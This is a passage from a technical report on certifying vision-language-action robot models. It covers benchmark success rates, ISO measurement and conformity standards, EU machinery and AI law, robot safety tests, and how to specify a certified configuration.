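# Certification testing for vision-language-action models: from benchmark scores to reproducible evidence

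## What a certificate claims and what it asks of a test

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed starting scenes and scoring rules, and report the share of attempts that succeed. In certification, by contrast, an independent body states in writing that a defined product meets defined requirements. No official certification scheme for VLA models appears to exist as of December 2026, but the general rules for certifying products and the measurement standards for tests are well established. Together they determine much of what a test of a VLA model would have to provide before anyone could base a certificate on it.

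### From camera image to robot movement

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes a three-part design that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder converts each patch of the camera image into numerical features. A language model processes those features together with an instruction, such as "put the red block in the bowl". An action decoder then converts the language model's output into commands for the arm and gripper. Some models also read the robot's joint angles and gripper position (its proprioceptive state). A trained model that controls a robot is called a policy, which is a mapping from what the robot observes to what it does next.

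Most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Developers collect demonstrations, often by steering a robot remotely, and train the network to make the demonstrated action likely given the image and the instruction. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, learned from 970,000 demonstration episodes. Because nobody writes down the rule by which the arm moves, a reviewer can't inspect it and must rely largely on testing the model's behaviour.

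Many current policies predict a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from a single observation. The robot carries out the whole chunk before the policy uses new camera images to predict the next one. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of ten actions lasts half a second, and a hand that enters the scene during that time has no effect on the planned motion until the next images arrive. Several designs also generate actions by refining random noise, so the same image and instruction can lead to different movements on different runs. The robot's behavior therefore depends on settings outside the trained weights, such as the chunk length, and an observer learns little from a single attempt.

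### From one episode to a success rate

LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, is a convenient example. As *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes it, the simulator contains a Franka Panda arm, one camera that views the scene from outside and another on the robot's wrist. Each action is seven numbers covering the hand's translation, its rotation and the gripper. Each task has an instruction, stored starting states and a success predicate, a condition on the simulated scene such as "the bowl is on the plate". An episode starts from a stored state and runs until the predicate becomes true or time runs out. The success checker, the code that evaluates the predicate, then records a success or a failure.

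*vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation harness, which is software that connects models to benchmarks and runs the episodes. Its LIBERO run has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 episodes per task, for a total of 2,000 episodes. The success rate is the number of successful episodes divided by 2,000. The measured rate was 97.7% for the model π0.5 and 76.2% for OpenVLA.

A success rate leaves out much of what happened in each trial. An arm that sets the bowl down gently and an arm that sweeps a glass off the table on its way to the plate are both scored as successful, unless the success predicate includes a condition about the glass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their harness reports only success, and they list safety, efficiency and partial progress among the things it does not yet measure.

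### "Better on these tasks" against "good enough within these limits"

The two LIBERO figures support a comparative claim, that π0.5 succeeded at these tasks more often than OpenVLA did in this simulator with these settings. That may be enough for a researcher choosing between training methods. But each success rate depends on the whole combination of model, software, cameras and tasks. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) makes this point in its title.

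A certificate makes a different kind of claim, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. The terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes standards but does not certify anything. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, and attestation as the issuing of such a statement. Attestation is a declaration if the maker issues the statement, and certification if it comes from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. ISO adds that the assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee.

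Suppose version 3.2 of a model's weights, on a specific arm with a specific gripper and two specific cameras, is certified to move sealed bottles from a table to a crate in at least 95% of attempts, in a lit packing room that people do not enter. The weights, arm, gripper and cameras are the certified configuration, and the 95% success rate is the requirement. The bottles, the light and the absence of people are the operating limits, part of what ISO would call the scope of attestation. The certificate does not compare the model with others, so a policy that reaches 90% fails even if it is the best of ten.

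A certificate's claim can be false for the person who relies on it if it leaves out the limits. Choi and colleagues measured 96.7% on LIBERO for OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained relative of OpenVLA. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that varies the hardware set-up, moved the camera. At the fourth level of displacement, the same model's score fell to 0.23 on one of the LIBERO suites, although the scene was still in view. A certificate based on the first score would not apply to a buyer who mounts the camera on a different bracket.

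Machine-learning papers use "certified" in another sense. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a defence against physical visual attacks, and its certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the policy's actions stay consistent under such an attack. The paper states that consistent actions do not imply a completed task. Its evaluation therefore records whether the defended robot succeeded in each episode and whether the guarantee held at every query of the policy, and it counts a certified success only when both are true. A manufacturer could offer such a guarantee to a certification body as evidence, but the guarantee is not certification in ISO's sense because it involves no third party and no product requirement.

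### What the test has to deliver

Buyers, regulators and bystanders will rely on a certificate without having seen the test. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for certification bodies, attributes the value of certification to this trust. Seven requirements for the test follow from it. Most already appear in standards in general form, but applying them to VLA models is still a proposal.

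A test is valid if it measures what the certificate names. ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), ties validation to an intended use. It gives the example of a method for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum but may not assume will work there. Similarly, showing that a robot policy succeeds at a task does not show that it follows the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* checks this by holding the starting scene fixed and changing only the instruction, either by swapping a noun or by substituting a random sentence. A policy that carries on with the original task after a random sentence was relying on the scene rather than the instruction. Its success rate may be correct as a count, but a certifier who took it as proof that the policy follows instructions would approve a robot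 that fetches the usual object whatever the operator asks for.

The pass criterion has to be set before anyone sees the results. *LIBERO-RIG* first used an admission rule that excluded some test conditions from the score, then audited the rule's effect on four baseline models. The rule had raised average scores by only 0.007 to 0.016, but it favoured the less robust models, reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 on the table-height tests, and removed the conditions that separated models best, including one where OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.02 and π0.5 scored 0.38. The developers dropped the rule and now count all 210 conditions and every episode. Excluding conditions that look unfair is reasonable, and the developers appear to have acted in good faith, yet the rule still changed which model came out ahead. A manufacturer with a product to sell could usually find a reasonable rule that lets it pass, if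 it could choose the rule after seeing the scores.

A certificate also has to account for uncertainty in the test results. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested policies on a low-cost arm with 20 episodes per task. The VLA model SmolVLA averaged 32.5% and an older method, ACT, averaged 33.75%. The paper cautions that this gap amounts to a small number of trials; in a set of 80 episodes, 1.25 points is one episode. The problem is worse when a test has a pass mark. Nineteen successes in 20 trials is 95%, which appears to meet the bottle requirement. But a policy with a true success rate of 80% will do at least that well in about 7 of every 100 such tests, assuming independent trials. A certifier who looks only at the percentage will therefore sometimes approve a robot that fails four times as often as the certificate allows. ISO/IEC 17025 addresses this with a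 decision rule, which sets how uncertainty counts when a laboratory states conformity. According to LabRulez's *A new ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories*, laboratories must document the rule and agree it with the customer. Confidence bounds are the usual tool for writing one.

### Accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility

The next two demands are repeatability and reproducibility, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), distinguishes them. It defines accuracy as how close a test result is to the true value, and divides it into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the long-run average is to the true value, and bias is the difference between the two. Precision is how close independent results are to one another, whether or not they are correct. For example, a bathroom scale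 that always reads two kilograms too high is precise but has a bias of two kilograms.

Repeatability is precision under the most favourable conditions: the same method, operator, equipment and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different laboratories, with different operators and different equipment, apply the same method to identical items. The basic model behind the standard writes a single result as

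y = m + B + e

where m is the general mean, B is the bias peculiar to one laboratory and e is random error. Two runs in one laboratory share the same B, so only e can make them differ. Two runs in different laboratories differ through both terms, and the variance between their results includes the variance of B as well as the variance of e. The consequence is easy to miss. A laboratory cannot discover its own B by repeating the test, however often it does so.

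While reproducing published scores, Choi and colleagues found that feeding the model X-VLA its proprioceptive state from the wrong source in the simulator cut its LIBERO success rate from 97.8% to 42%. A laboratory with that mistake in its code could rerun the benchmark and get roughly 42% each time, a repeatable result that is about 55 points too low. They found errors like this only by comparing intermediate values, step by step, with those from the original developers' code. After such corrections, five of the six models they ran on LIBERO came within one point of the published scores and the sixth within about two, so the failure is avoidable.

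Repeating the same test can give different results. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) took the positioning test for industrial arms from the standard ISO 9283 and ran the complete procedure three times on each of two robots. On a UR10e industrial arm, the average displacement was 0.017 mm, consistent across runs to the fifth decimal place. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the three averages differed substantially. They acknowledge that the humanoid's own unsteadiness may explain part of the difference, but a certifier still faces a procedure whose result could change from one run to the next. They also ran a published risk test for automated vehicles in pairs, using its developers' open-source code, and the two runs in a pair often disagreed widely. Because the test draws random samples, sharing its code does not guarantee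 matching results.

ISO 5725 needs adjustment before it can be applied to VLA episodes, because it covers methods that give one value on a continuous scale, and an episode gives a pass or a fail. ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) acknowledges that the 5725 series is mathematically unsuitable for such data and collects alternatives. The spread of a pass/fail result depends on its average. If the true success rate is p, the variance of one episode is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a policy that succeeds half the time and about 0.02 for one that succeeds 98% of the time. A careful laboratory testing a mediocre policy will therefore see more scatter than a careless laboratory testing an excellent one. A rate over 2,000 episodes is nearly continuous, and ISO 5725 allows a result calculated from many observations, but the scatter still depends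 on p, so a single figure for "the precision of this test" would mislead. The definitions of repeatability and reproducibility still apply, but the formulas for estimating them need replacing.

### Manufacturer, laboratory, certification body

The remaining demands, independence and traceable records, concern people and paperwork more than robots. Three parties divide the work.

The manufacturer makes the product and applies for the certificate. With a VLA model it is less obvious who fills this role, because one company may train the model, another may build the arm and a third may combine the two with cameras and a gripper. One of them has to answer for the complete configuration, since the certificate covers all of it. The test laboratory runs the tests, and ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for its competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The certification body, which works under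 ISO/IEC 17065, reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant the certificate. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent.

The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, which accredits certifiers, sets out how a certifier must stay independent of its clients. A certifier may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain the product it certifies, and it may not sell its clients consultancy. Any testing it relies on must meet ISO/IEC 17025. Whoever reviews the results and decides on certification must not have taken part in the evaluation. However, a certifier may use a client's own laboratory if it manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. It may also accept results from before the application, which could include a developer's published benchmark score, if it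 takes responsibility for them and satisfies itself about the body that produced them.

Current VLA scores have no such second party. Choi and colleagues compiled a leaderboard of 657 published results and state that nobody has independently verified them. Of the more than 509 models on it, 81% have a result on only one benchmark. In most cases, the developers presumably chose the benchmark and settings and ran the episodes themselves. Even an honest developer can end up publishing the most flattering combination of benchmark and settings, because combinations that score poorly look like bugs and get fixed.

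Records let an outsider check a certificate's claims. According to *7.5 Technical Records*, a paraphrase of that clause in ISO/IEC 17025, they should contain enough information to identify what affected a result and to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. Research papers often omit some of this information. For example, OpenVLA's evaluation code trims the edges of each camera image, but the paper on the model does not mention it, and leaving out the step lowers the score by about three points. That difference can decide whether a model meets a 95% requirement, and without a record neither side in a dispute could show which had run the right test. The harness from Choi and colleagues is a good start, since it writes a file for every run with the software version, the benchmark configuration and the outcome of each episode. For a physical robot, the file would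 also need to record the gripper, the camera positions and the state of the hardware on the day.

### The survey's "certification process"

The word "certification" already appears in the VLA literature. Li and colleagues write that evaluation has evolved into a "multi-layered certification process", whose layers are benchmarks. VLA-Arena measures basic capability. VLA-Risk adds disturbances to images and instructions, over 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes. ASIMOV tests agreement with safety rules derived from human consensus, and HazardArena presents pairs of similar scenes in which the same action is harmless in one and dangerous in the other.

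This is a fair description of testing, and it covers more questions than a success rate can, but it lacks nearly everything in ISO's definition of certification. None of the layers sets a level that a product must reach. The object under test is a model, with no particular robot or place of use specified. No third party reviews the results, and nobody makes a certification decision or issues a statement that could be withdrawn after a later failure. The survey lists standardized evaluation among the field's open problems, so it probably uses "certification" loosely and doesn't claim that a scheme exists. The four benchmarks may well serve as test methods in a future scheme if they meet the demands above.

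### The order of the work

The demands of certification suggest a sequence of work, although no official body prescribes one for VLA models. A certifier first identifies the requirements in existing laws and standards. The manufacturer and certifier then write down the certified configuration, the operating limits and the pass criterion. That document guides the choice of benchmarks, and an audit of what their scores measure narrows the list to usable tests. Engineers specify the software and computers precisely enough to make simulated results repeatable, then hand over a test package that another laboratory can run. Testers use the package to measure harm and search for failures, and they list the scenes that warrant physical trials. Statisticians use the pass criterion and this list to calculate how many trials are needed and how many of them simulation can replace. Laboratories at several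 sites run the physical trials and send their records to the certification body, which reviews them and issues the certificate if the evidence suffices. If the weights or camera later change, some of this work must be repeated.

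## What robot safety rules and test standards require today

The existing requirements for a robot that runs a VLA model come from European Union law, ISO's safety standards for robots, and performance tests by bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of these texts deal with robots in general. They give a certifier a lot of guidance on the arm, the stop circuit and the paperwork, but much less on the VLA policy.

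### Who has to assess the robot

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It has no category for VLA models. It covers machinery, which roughly means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of them moving, joined together for a specific application. A bare robot arm is only "partly completed machinery" because it can't perform a specific application by itself. So the company that adds the gripper, cameras and policy and sells the result as a bottle packer is normally the manufacturer, and it takes responsibility for the whole machine by signing the declaration of conformity.

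The Regulation excludes machines built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which probably include many of the robots on which researchers now run VLA models. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that EU law on electrical or radio equipment already covers. Some home robots might count as such appliances.

By default, the manufacturer assesses its own machine. The exceptions are listed in the two parts of Annex I. For anything in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a member state. The manufacturer can choose one of three routes: the body examines a specimen of the design and the manufacturer then checks that production matches it, the body approves the manufacturer's full quality system, or the body verifies each unit. Draft minutes of the European Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that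 manufacturers cannot self-declare conformity for these products.

Part B is more lenient. It includes protective devices that detect people and logic units that carry out safety functions, which a manufacturer may assess itself if it fully applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. When the expert group met in April 2026, the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standards under the new Regulation.

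Part A has two entries for systems that use machine learning, one for safety components sold separately and one for systems embedded in a machine. Both cover systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and carry out safety functions. A safety function protects people, and its failure could increase the risk.

The bottle packer shows why that last condition matters. If the robot works behind a fence, and a conventional switch on the gate stops the arm when someone opens it, the switch protects people and the policy only packs bottles. The manufacturer can then assess the robot without an outside body. If the manufacturer removes the fence and relies on the policy to notice a hand and stop, the policy becomes the safety function. The robot may then need a notified body, whose identification number would follow the CE mark on the machine. (For an embedded system, the body's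 involvement extends only to that system.) Most manufacturers will presumably keep the fence or use a certified scanner. That is sensible engineering, but it also means that a VLA robot can lawfully reach the European market without any outside body having tested its policy.

A certificate issued outside the EU may not be accepted there. Notified bodies under the Regulation must be established in a member state. Corriere del Ticino's *Macchinari svizzeri, dal 2027 arrivano nuovi ostacoli per l'export verso l'Ue* (2026) reports that some high-risk Swiss machines will need certification in the EU as well, because Switzerland and the EU have not updated their agreement on recognising each other's assessments.

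### Frozen weights and "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which is a serious omission for VLA models. Developers usually train a policy, freeze its weights and ship it, and it is unclear whether a network that no longer learns has self-evolving behaviour.

On a narrow reading, Part A would not cover a frozen policy, even if that policy were the only safeguard against a moving arm hitting someone's hand. The safety requirements in Annex III refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that the drafters had in mind machines that change after sale.

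The testing and certification company Intertek takes the wider reading in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*. It argues that the term concerns a system's capability to adapt, so pre-trained models may also qualify if they adapt their behaviour during operation. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the Regulation's criteria give it some support. The Commission may place a category of high-risk machinery in Part A when harmonised standards are lacking, or when existing risk assessment methods leave some uncertainty about a new technology. Both conditions apply about equally to a frozen network and to one that keeps learning. The wider reading therefore fits the Regulation's purpose, although the narrow one fits its wording better.

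The Commission's guide to the Regulation, which is influential but not binding, would be the natural place to settle this. According to *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, a page last updated on 11 November 2026 by the compliance software vendor IBF Solutions, the Commission has released four chapters, on corruption of software and control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, but the guide's editors had not yet fully agreed on the part about AI safety functions. A manufacturer that wants to sell a fence-free VLA robot in January 2027 therefore can't be sure whether it needs a notified body, and the cautious choice is to involve one.

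### What the control system must do

Whoever assesses it, the robot has to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, several of which bear directly on a learned policy. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. No moving part, or piece the machine is holding, may fall or fly off, so a dropped glass bottle is a safety matter as well as a failed episode. The machine must also identify the software it needs for safe operation and keep evidence of any change to it, which gives a certifier some of the traceability that benchmark results lack.

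The European Union imposes further duties for machines that combine self-evolving behaviour with some autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep each record for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine should also communicate its planned actions to operators in a form they can understand, which is difficult for a network that outputs seven numbers at a time.

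The most demanding of these duties is that the control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Enforcing the movement space is routine, because many industrial arms already have safety-rated limits that take effect when a joint leaves a set range, and those limits work the same way whatever produces the motion. Keeping the machine to its task is much harder. A position monitor can keep the gripper inside a set volume above the table, but it can't distinguish moving a bottle to the crate from pouring the bottle out. To check that the machine keeps to its task, a tester would need a list of what counts as the task and a way to provoke the policy into departing from it, and the Regulation provides neither.

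### The AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Until July 2026, a robot maker could expect both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to apply to a single component. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's product list, so most of the high-risk duties no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of Regulation 2026/1744.

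*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes that this amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. That could come as late as eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, manufacturers have general duties about control systems but, for most machines, no AI-specific duties under either law.

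It is also unclear how many VLA robots the new requirements will reach. Broadly, the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. The amended text excludes AI that serves solely for automation, convenience or performance, but then brings it back in if its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that swings an arm near people is automation, and its failure could injure someone, so it may well be a safety component in this sense even when a scanner does the protecting. But the condition about third-party assessment leads straight back to Annex I of the Machinery Regulation and the unsettled word "self-evolving". If the narrow reading prevails, a frozen policy will probably escape the AI requirements too. (A robot can still be high-risk because of its use, for instance if it performs remote biometric identification.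 IBF Solutions gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for that group.)

Harmonised standards normally supply the technical detail, but EUROGIP found in August 2026 that none yet dealt with AI under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, the amendment lets makers of high-risk AI in machinery rely on the AI Act's standards. The first of these, EN 18286:2026, was cited on 14 October 2026 and covers AI providers' quality management systems. It does not specify how many times a manufacturer should test a robot's response to a hand placed in front of it.

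### What ISO's robot standards have testers measure

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The edition also includes material from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a space with people.

The simplest test is a stopping test. Testers run the arm at set speeds, payloads and extensions, trigger a stop, and record how long the arm takes to come to rest and how far it travels. A dedicated safety circuit stops the arm independently of the policy, so an unfinished chunk of actions doesn't affect the stop. An existing stopping test is therefore still valid for a VLA robot with the same arm and load.

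The contact test applies to robots that may touch people. Testers drive the arm into a sensor behind a spring and a soft pad, which stand in for a part of the body, and compare the measured force and pressure with a limit. For a hand, ISO/TS 15066 sets 140 newtons for sustained contact, such as trapping, and twice that for a brief impact. The specification also gives a simple model for the highest permissible speed on impact:

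v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_H is its effective mass, and m_R is the robot's effective mass, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload, m_R is 11 kg. With the specification's values for a hand (0.6 kg and 75 newtons per millimetre), the speed limit is about 1.4 metres a second, though the separate limit on pressure may require a lower speed.

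The formula has no term for the policy, and if a safety controller caps the speed, the policy can't raise it. Pressure is harder to certify because it depends on what the robot is holding. A conventional packing robot holds the same bottle every time, so testers can measure contact with that bottle. A VLA robot picks up different objects depending on the instruction and the scene, and a pair of scissors concentrates the same force on a far smaller area. Testers can still use the same measuring method, but the result holds only for the objects they tested, or for less hazardous ones.

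The third measurement is the distance a robot needs from a person to stop before they reach it. That distance must at least cover how far both of them move while the system reacts and the arm brakes, plus allowances for measurement error. With a certified scanner, the reaction time is a known fraction of a second. If the policy has to notice the person, the delay also includes the rest of the current action chunk. During half a second without new observations, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed that ISO standards commonly assume, comes 0.8 metres closer, and the arm's own travel adds to that. A tester can measure this delay, but the calculation also assumes that the policy detects the person, which is harder to establish because a policy might not react to someone in an unfamiliar coat.

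ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, has the same limit. It grades a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, a common grade for robots, means a probability between one in ten million and one in a million. Engineers calculate this from the reliability of the components, the arrangement of redundant channels and the share of faults that the system detects. These calculations cover parts that break, and the standard also requires a disciplined process for writing software. But a network can overlook a person without any part breaking, and no component table lists its failure rate. Engineers can instead estimate the rate from trials, but rates this low require a very large number of them.

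ISO has begun to address AI in safety, but the two documents IBF Solutions points to are technical reports, which set no requirements that a product could pass or fail. ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) covers what machine learning implies for the risk assessment of machinery. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions and describes risk factors and available methods.

### Service robots and legged robots

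ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as a mobile servant that fetches objects at home. It is more relevant to VLA models than the industrial standards are because it treats wrong autonomous decisions as a separate hazard, but it has no trial protocol for a policy that takes open-ended instructions. ISO's revision of the standard extends its scope to service robots in general.

The stopping test assumes that a machine without power is safe, and legged robots break that assumption. A fixed arm stays in place with its brakes on, but a humanoid keeps its balance by moving, so if an emergency stop cuts the power, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO 25785-1 is to cover industrial mobile robots of this kind. Saidi's slides, *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*, list it as still an early working draft in June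 2026. They also list "Lack of Safety Standards for Physical AI" among the pressures on American manufacturers. Until ISO finishes the standard, a certifier of a humanoid would have to work out for itself what a safe stop is. If the humanoid's balance also depends on a learned controller, the stopping test would partly be a test of that controller.

### NIST's humanoid benchmark and other performance tests

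Safety standards do not cover how well a robot does its job. In April 2026, NIST proposed a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots. NIST designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2013 and 2014, and regards that contest as the last rigorous comparison of humanoids. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International says in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) that marketing videos have filled the gap since.

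NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* is a compact set of tasks that combine walking and handling objects, sometimes in confined spaces, and require a little scene understanding and decision making. Most derive from test methods that NIST has already standardised. They are meant to represent the minimum a buyer should expect of a commercial humanoid in a factory or a home. NIST will build a limited number of the test apparatuses and give them to American manufacturers and established regional test facilities. A manufacturer can run the tests itself or have NIST or a participating facility run them. Data-sharing agreements protect the manufacturer's intellectual property, and NIST will publish results in aggregate. The task list is still open to comment.

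This design is good for reproducibility because laboratories with the same physical apparatus have one fewer reason to get different results. NIST doesn't propose it as a basis for certificates, and it would have weaknesses as one. It has no pass mark, manufacturers may test their own robots, and buyers can't learn anything about a particular robot from aggregate results. NIST also plans to publish the designs and 3D models so that developers can train on them. A high score would then show that a robot can handle an apparatus it has practised on, but a VLA model that has learned one apparatus well may do much worse on another.

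ASTM's work on drones shows how a test method can lead to a credential. Its committee on response robots is standardising a set of flying tests that NIST developed. In the open-air version, a pilot flies defined paths and points the camera at targets inside buckets, and the course scales with the size of the aircraft. The tests produce scores, and each organisation that uses them sets its own pass mark. Saidi reports more than a thousand test proctors, and organisations have used the tests to certify thousands of pilots. A robot scheme could copy this separation of method and pass mark. However, examiners can expect a human pilot to carry a skill from the course to a real search, and they couldn't place the same trust in a robot. For manipulation, ASTM has a working group on grasp performance. NIST's assembly task boards are another candidate for a shared physical test, and laboratories around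 the world, including Google DeepMind, have replicated them.

NIST's project *Embodied AI and Data Generation for Robotics* is aimed specifically at learned robots. Its goals are to deploy AI systems in production-like settings, relate measures such as model accuracy to physical outcomes, and turn the results into guidelines and standards. So far it has a mixed physical and simulated testbed with two collaborative robots, and a dataset of manufactured objects. The project focuses mainly on productivity, so a certifier could use its methods more readily for claims about success rates than for claims about injuries.

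Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, presented its own benchmark in May 2026. According to The Robot Report, it covers humanoid safety and development with six criteria.

### China and private schemes

China is writing standards quickly. A draft from August 2026 calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, and China approved six national standards this year. A certifier would first need to find out how many of these standards contain a test that another laboratory could run on a learned policy.

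Companies also offer assessments. The certification company UL Solutions offers UL 3115 for products that contain AI, and NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory. Neither programme has the force of law, and a report from either would not replace an assessment by a notified body where the Machinery Regulation requires one. They might still help a manufacturer prepare its evidence. NVIDIA also sells computers and models for robots, so a certification body would have to check the laboratory's independence carefully before relying on its reports about robots that contain NVIDIA products.

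### Properties of a policy that have no standard test

A laboratory can already use published methods to measure a VLA robot's stopping distances and contact forces, verify its speed limits and inject faults into its safety circuit. For the policy, it would have to develop its own procedures, because no published standard appears to specify how to test the following properties.

No standard specifies which instructions to test a robot on or what share it must carry out correctly. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to stay within their task but gives no method for showing that they do. A test would have to include instructions the robot should refuse and objects it should leave alone.

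Industrial standards let a manufacturer state the conditions of use, which for a conventional robot are things like temperature and payload. Because a VLA model's behaviour can change with its surroundings, its conditions would have to include the camera angle, the lighting, the clutter on the table and the look of the objects. There is no agreed scale for how far any of these may vary before a test result stops applying. There is also no agreed way to report how much a policy's behaviour varies between runs.

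The most consequential omission is a method for testing a policy that serves as a safety function. A notified body that received such a policy in January 2027 would have to judge how often it fails to detect a person, with no standard set of people, postures and clothing to test and no rule for converting the results into a performance level. NIST has identified the same problem in automated driving. According to Saidi, regulators have no independent way to evaluate whether an automated vehicle's AI makes safe decisions before the vehicle goes on public roads. Carmakers and their regulators have worked on that problem for far longer than anyone has worked on certifying VLA models, so a robot standard with a tested method is unlikely to arrive soon. Until then, the manufacturer and the certifier have to write the missing requirements themselves for each robot and each use.

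## Fixing what is certified, where it may work and what counts as a pass

Before testing, the manufacturer and the certifier should agree on a document that sets out the certified configuration, the operating limits and the pass criteria. No official template appears to exist for VLA models. Hazard analysis, which supplies many of the pass criteria, is established practice in safety engineering, but most of the rest of the document is a proposal based on research results.

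In a hypothetical example, a small robot arm stands on a table beside a worker. A fine-tuned VLA model controls the arm, which moves items from a tote (an open plastic box) into bins, following instructions such as "put the tape in the left bin". The worker empties the bins and sometimes reaches into one while the arm is moving. The robot must reach at least 90% task success, with an unsafe event in under 1% of episodes, each at 95% confidence. Nobody could test these requirements as written, because they don't specify the arm, the items or what counts as an unsafe event.

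### The certified configuration

The configuration should list every part that affects the robot's behaviour and that someone could change without changing the product's name.

| Item | What to record | Why it belongs on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash (digital fingerprint) of the file | Two versions with the same name can behave differently |
| Fine-tuning data | Dataset version, with its objects and scenes | Testers need to know what the model has practised |
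| Image preprocessing | Cropping, resizing, colour order | The network receives the processed image, not the camera's original |
| Action format | Meaning and scaling of each number, chunk length | The same output can command different movements |
| Controller | Software version, gains, speed and force limits | The same command can produce a different path |
| Computer | Processor, driver, software libraries | A slower computer acts on older images |
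| Robot | Model, calibration, mounting position | Reach, payload and stopping distance depend on it |
| Gripper | Model, finger pads, maximum force | It limits what the robot can hold and how hard it can pinch |
| Cameras | Model, lens, exposure, position | The network learned to act from a particular view |

A hash of the weights already identifies the network, but the fine-tuning data help a reviewer work out which weaknesses to look for. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model π0 for a Franka arm in two ways. One version learned only from demonstrations of harmless tasks, while the other also saw demonstrations in which the robot backs away from a harmful instruction. The two versions did about equally well on harmless tasks, at 46.0% and 47.4%, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost no difference between them. But the first completed 39.6% of the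 hazardous tasks and the second 0.4%.

The action format can affect performance, though it is easy to overlook as a technicality. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) compares formats over more than 13,000 attempts on physical robots and reports significant differences. One choice is whether each action specifies a target position or a change from the current one. Chen and colleagues tried both with OpenVLA-OFT and found target positions more stable and more successful.

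Software entries can match exactly, but hardware entries need tolerances, because brackets shift and two cameras of the same model differ slightly. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where the tolerances must be tight. It tested six released robot models in simulation, all of which scored above 96% on the standard LIBERO tasks. Average success was 95% under changed lighting, but 58% when the camera view changed and 60% when the robot's appearance or build did. The models also differed a lot. With a changed robot, π0.5 succeeded 75% of the time and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 only 38%. A certifier therefore has to ask for measurements on each model and can't copy a camera tolerance from another model's certificate.

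For the gripper, some evidence comes from a controller that involves no learning. In *ROBOGATE*, a preprint from the company AgentAI, Kim (2026) ran a scripted pick-and-place program in simulation. The program lost its grip on the object 2,739 times in 20,000 episodes with a two-finger gripper and never in 10,000 with a suction gripper. The comparison is imperfect because the suction runs used a different arm and did not vary friction or object size, but it shows that a gripper can add or remove a whole type of failure.

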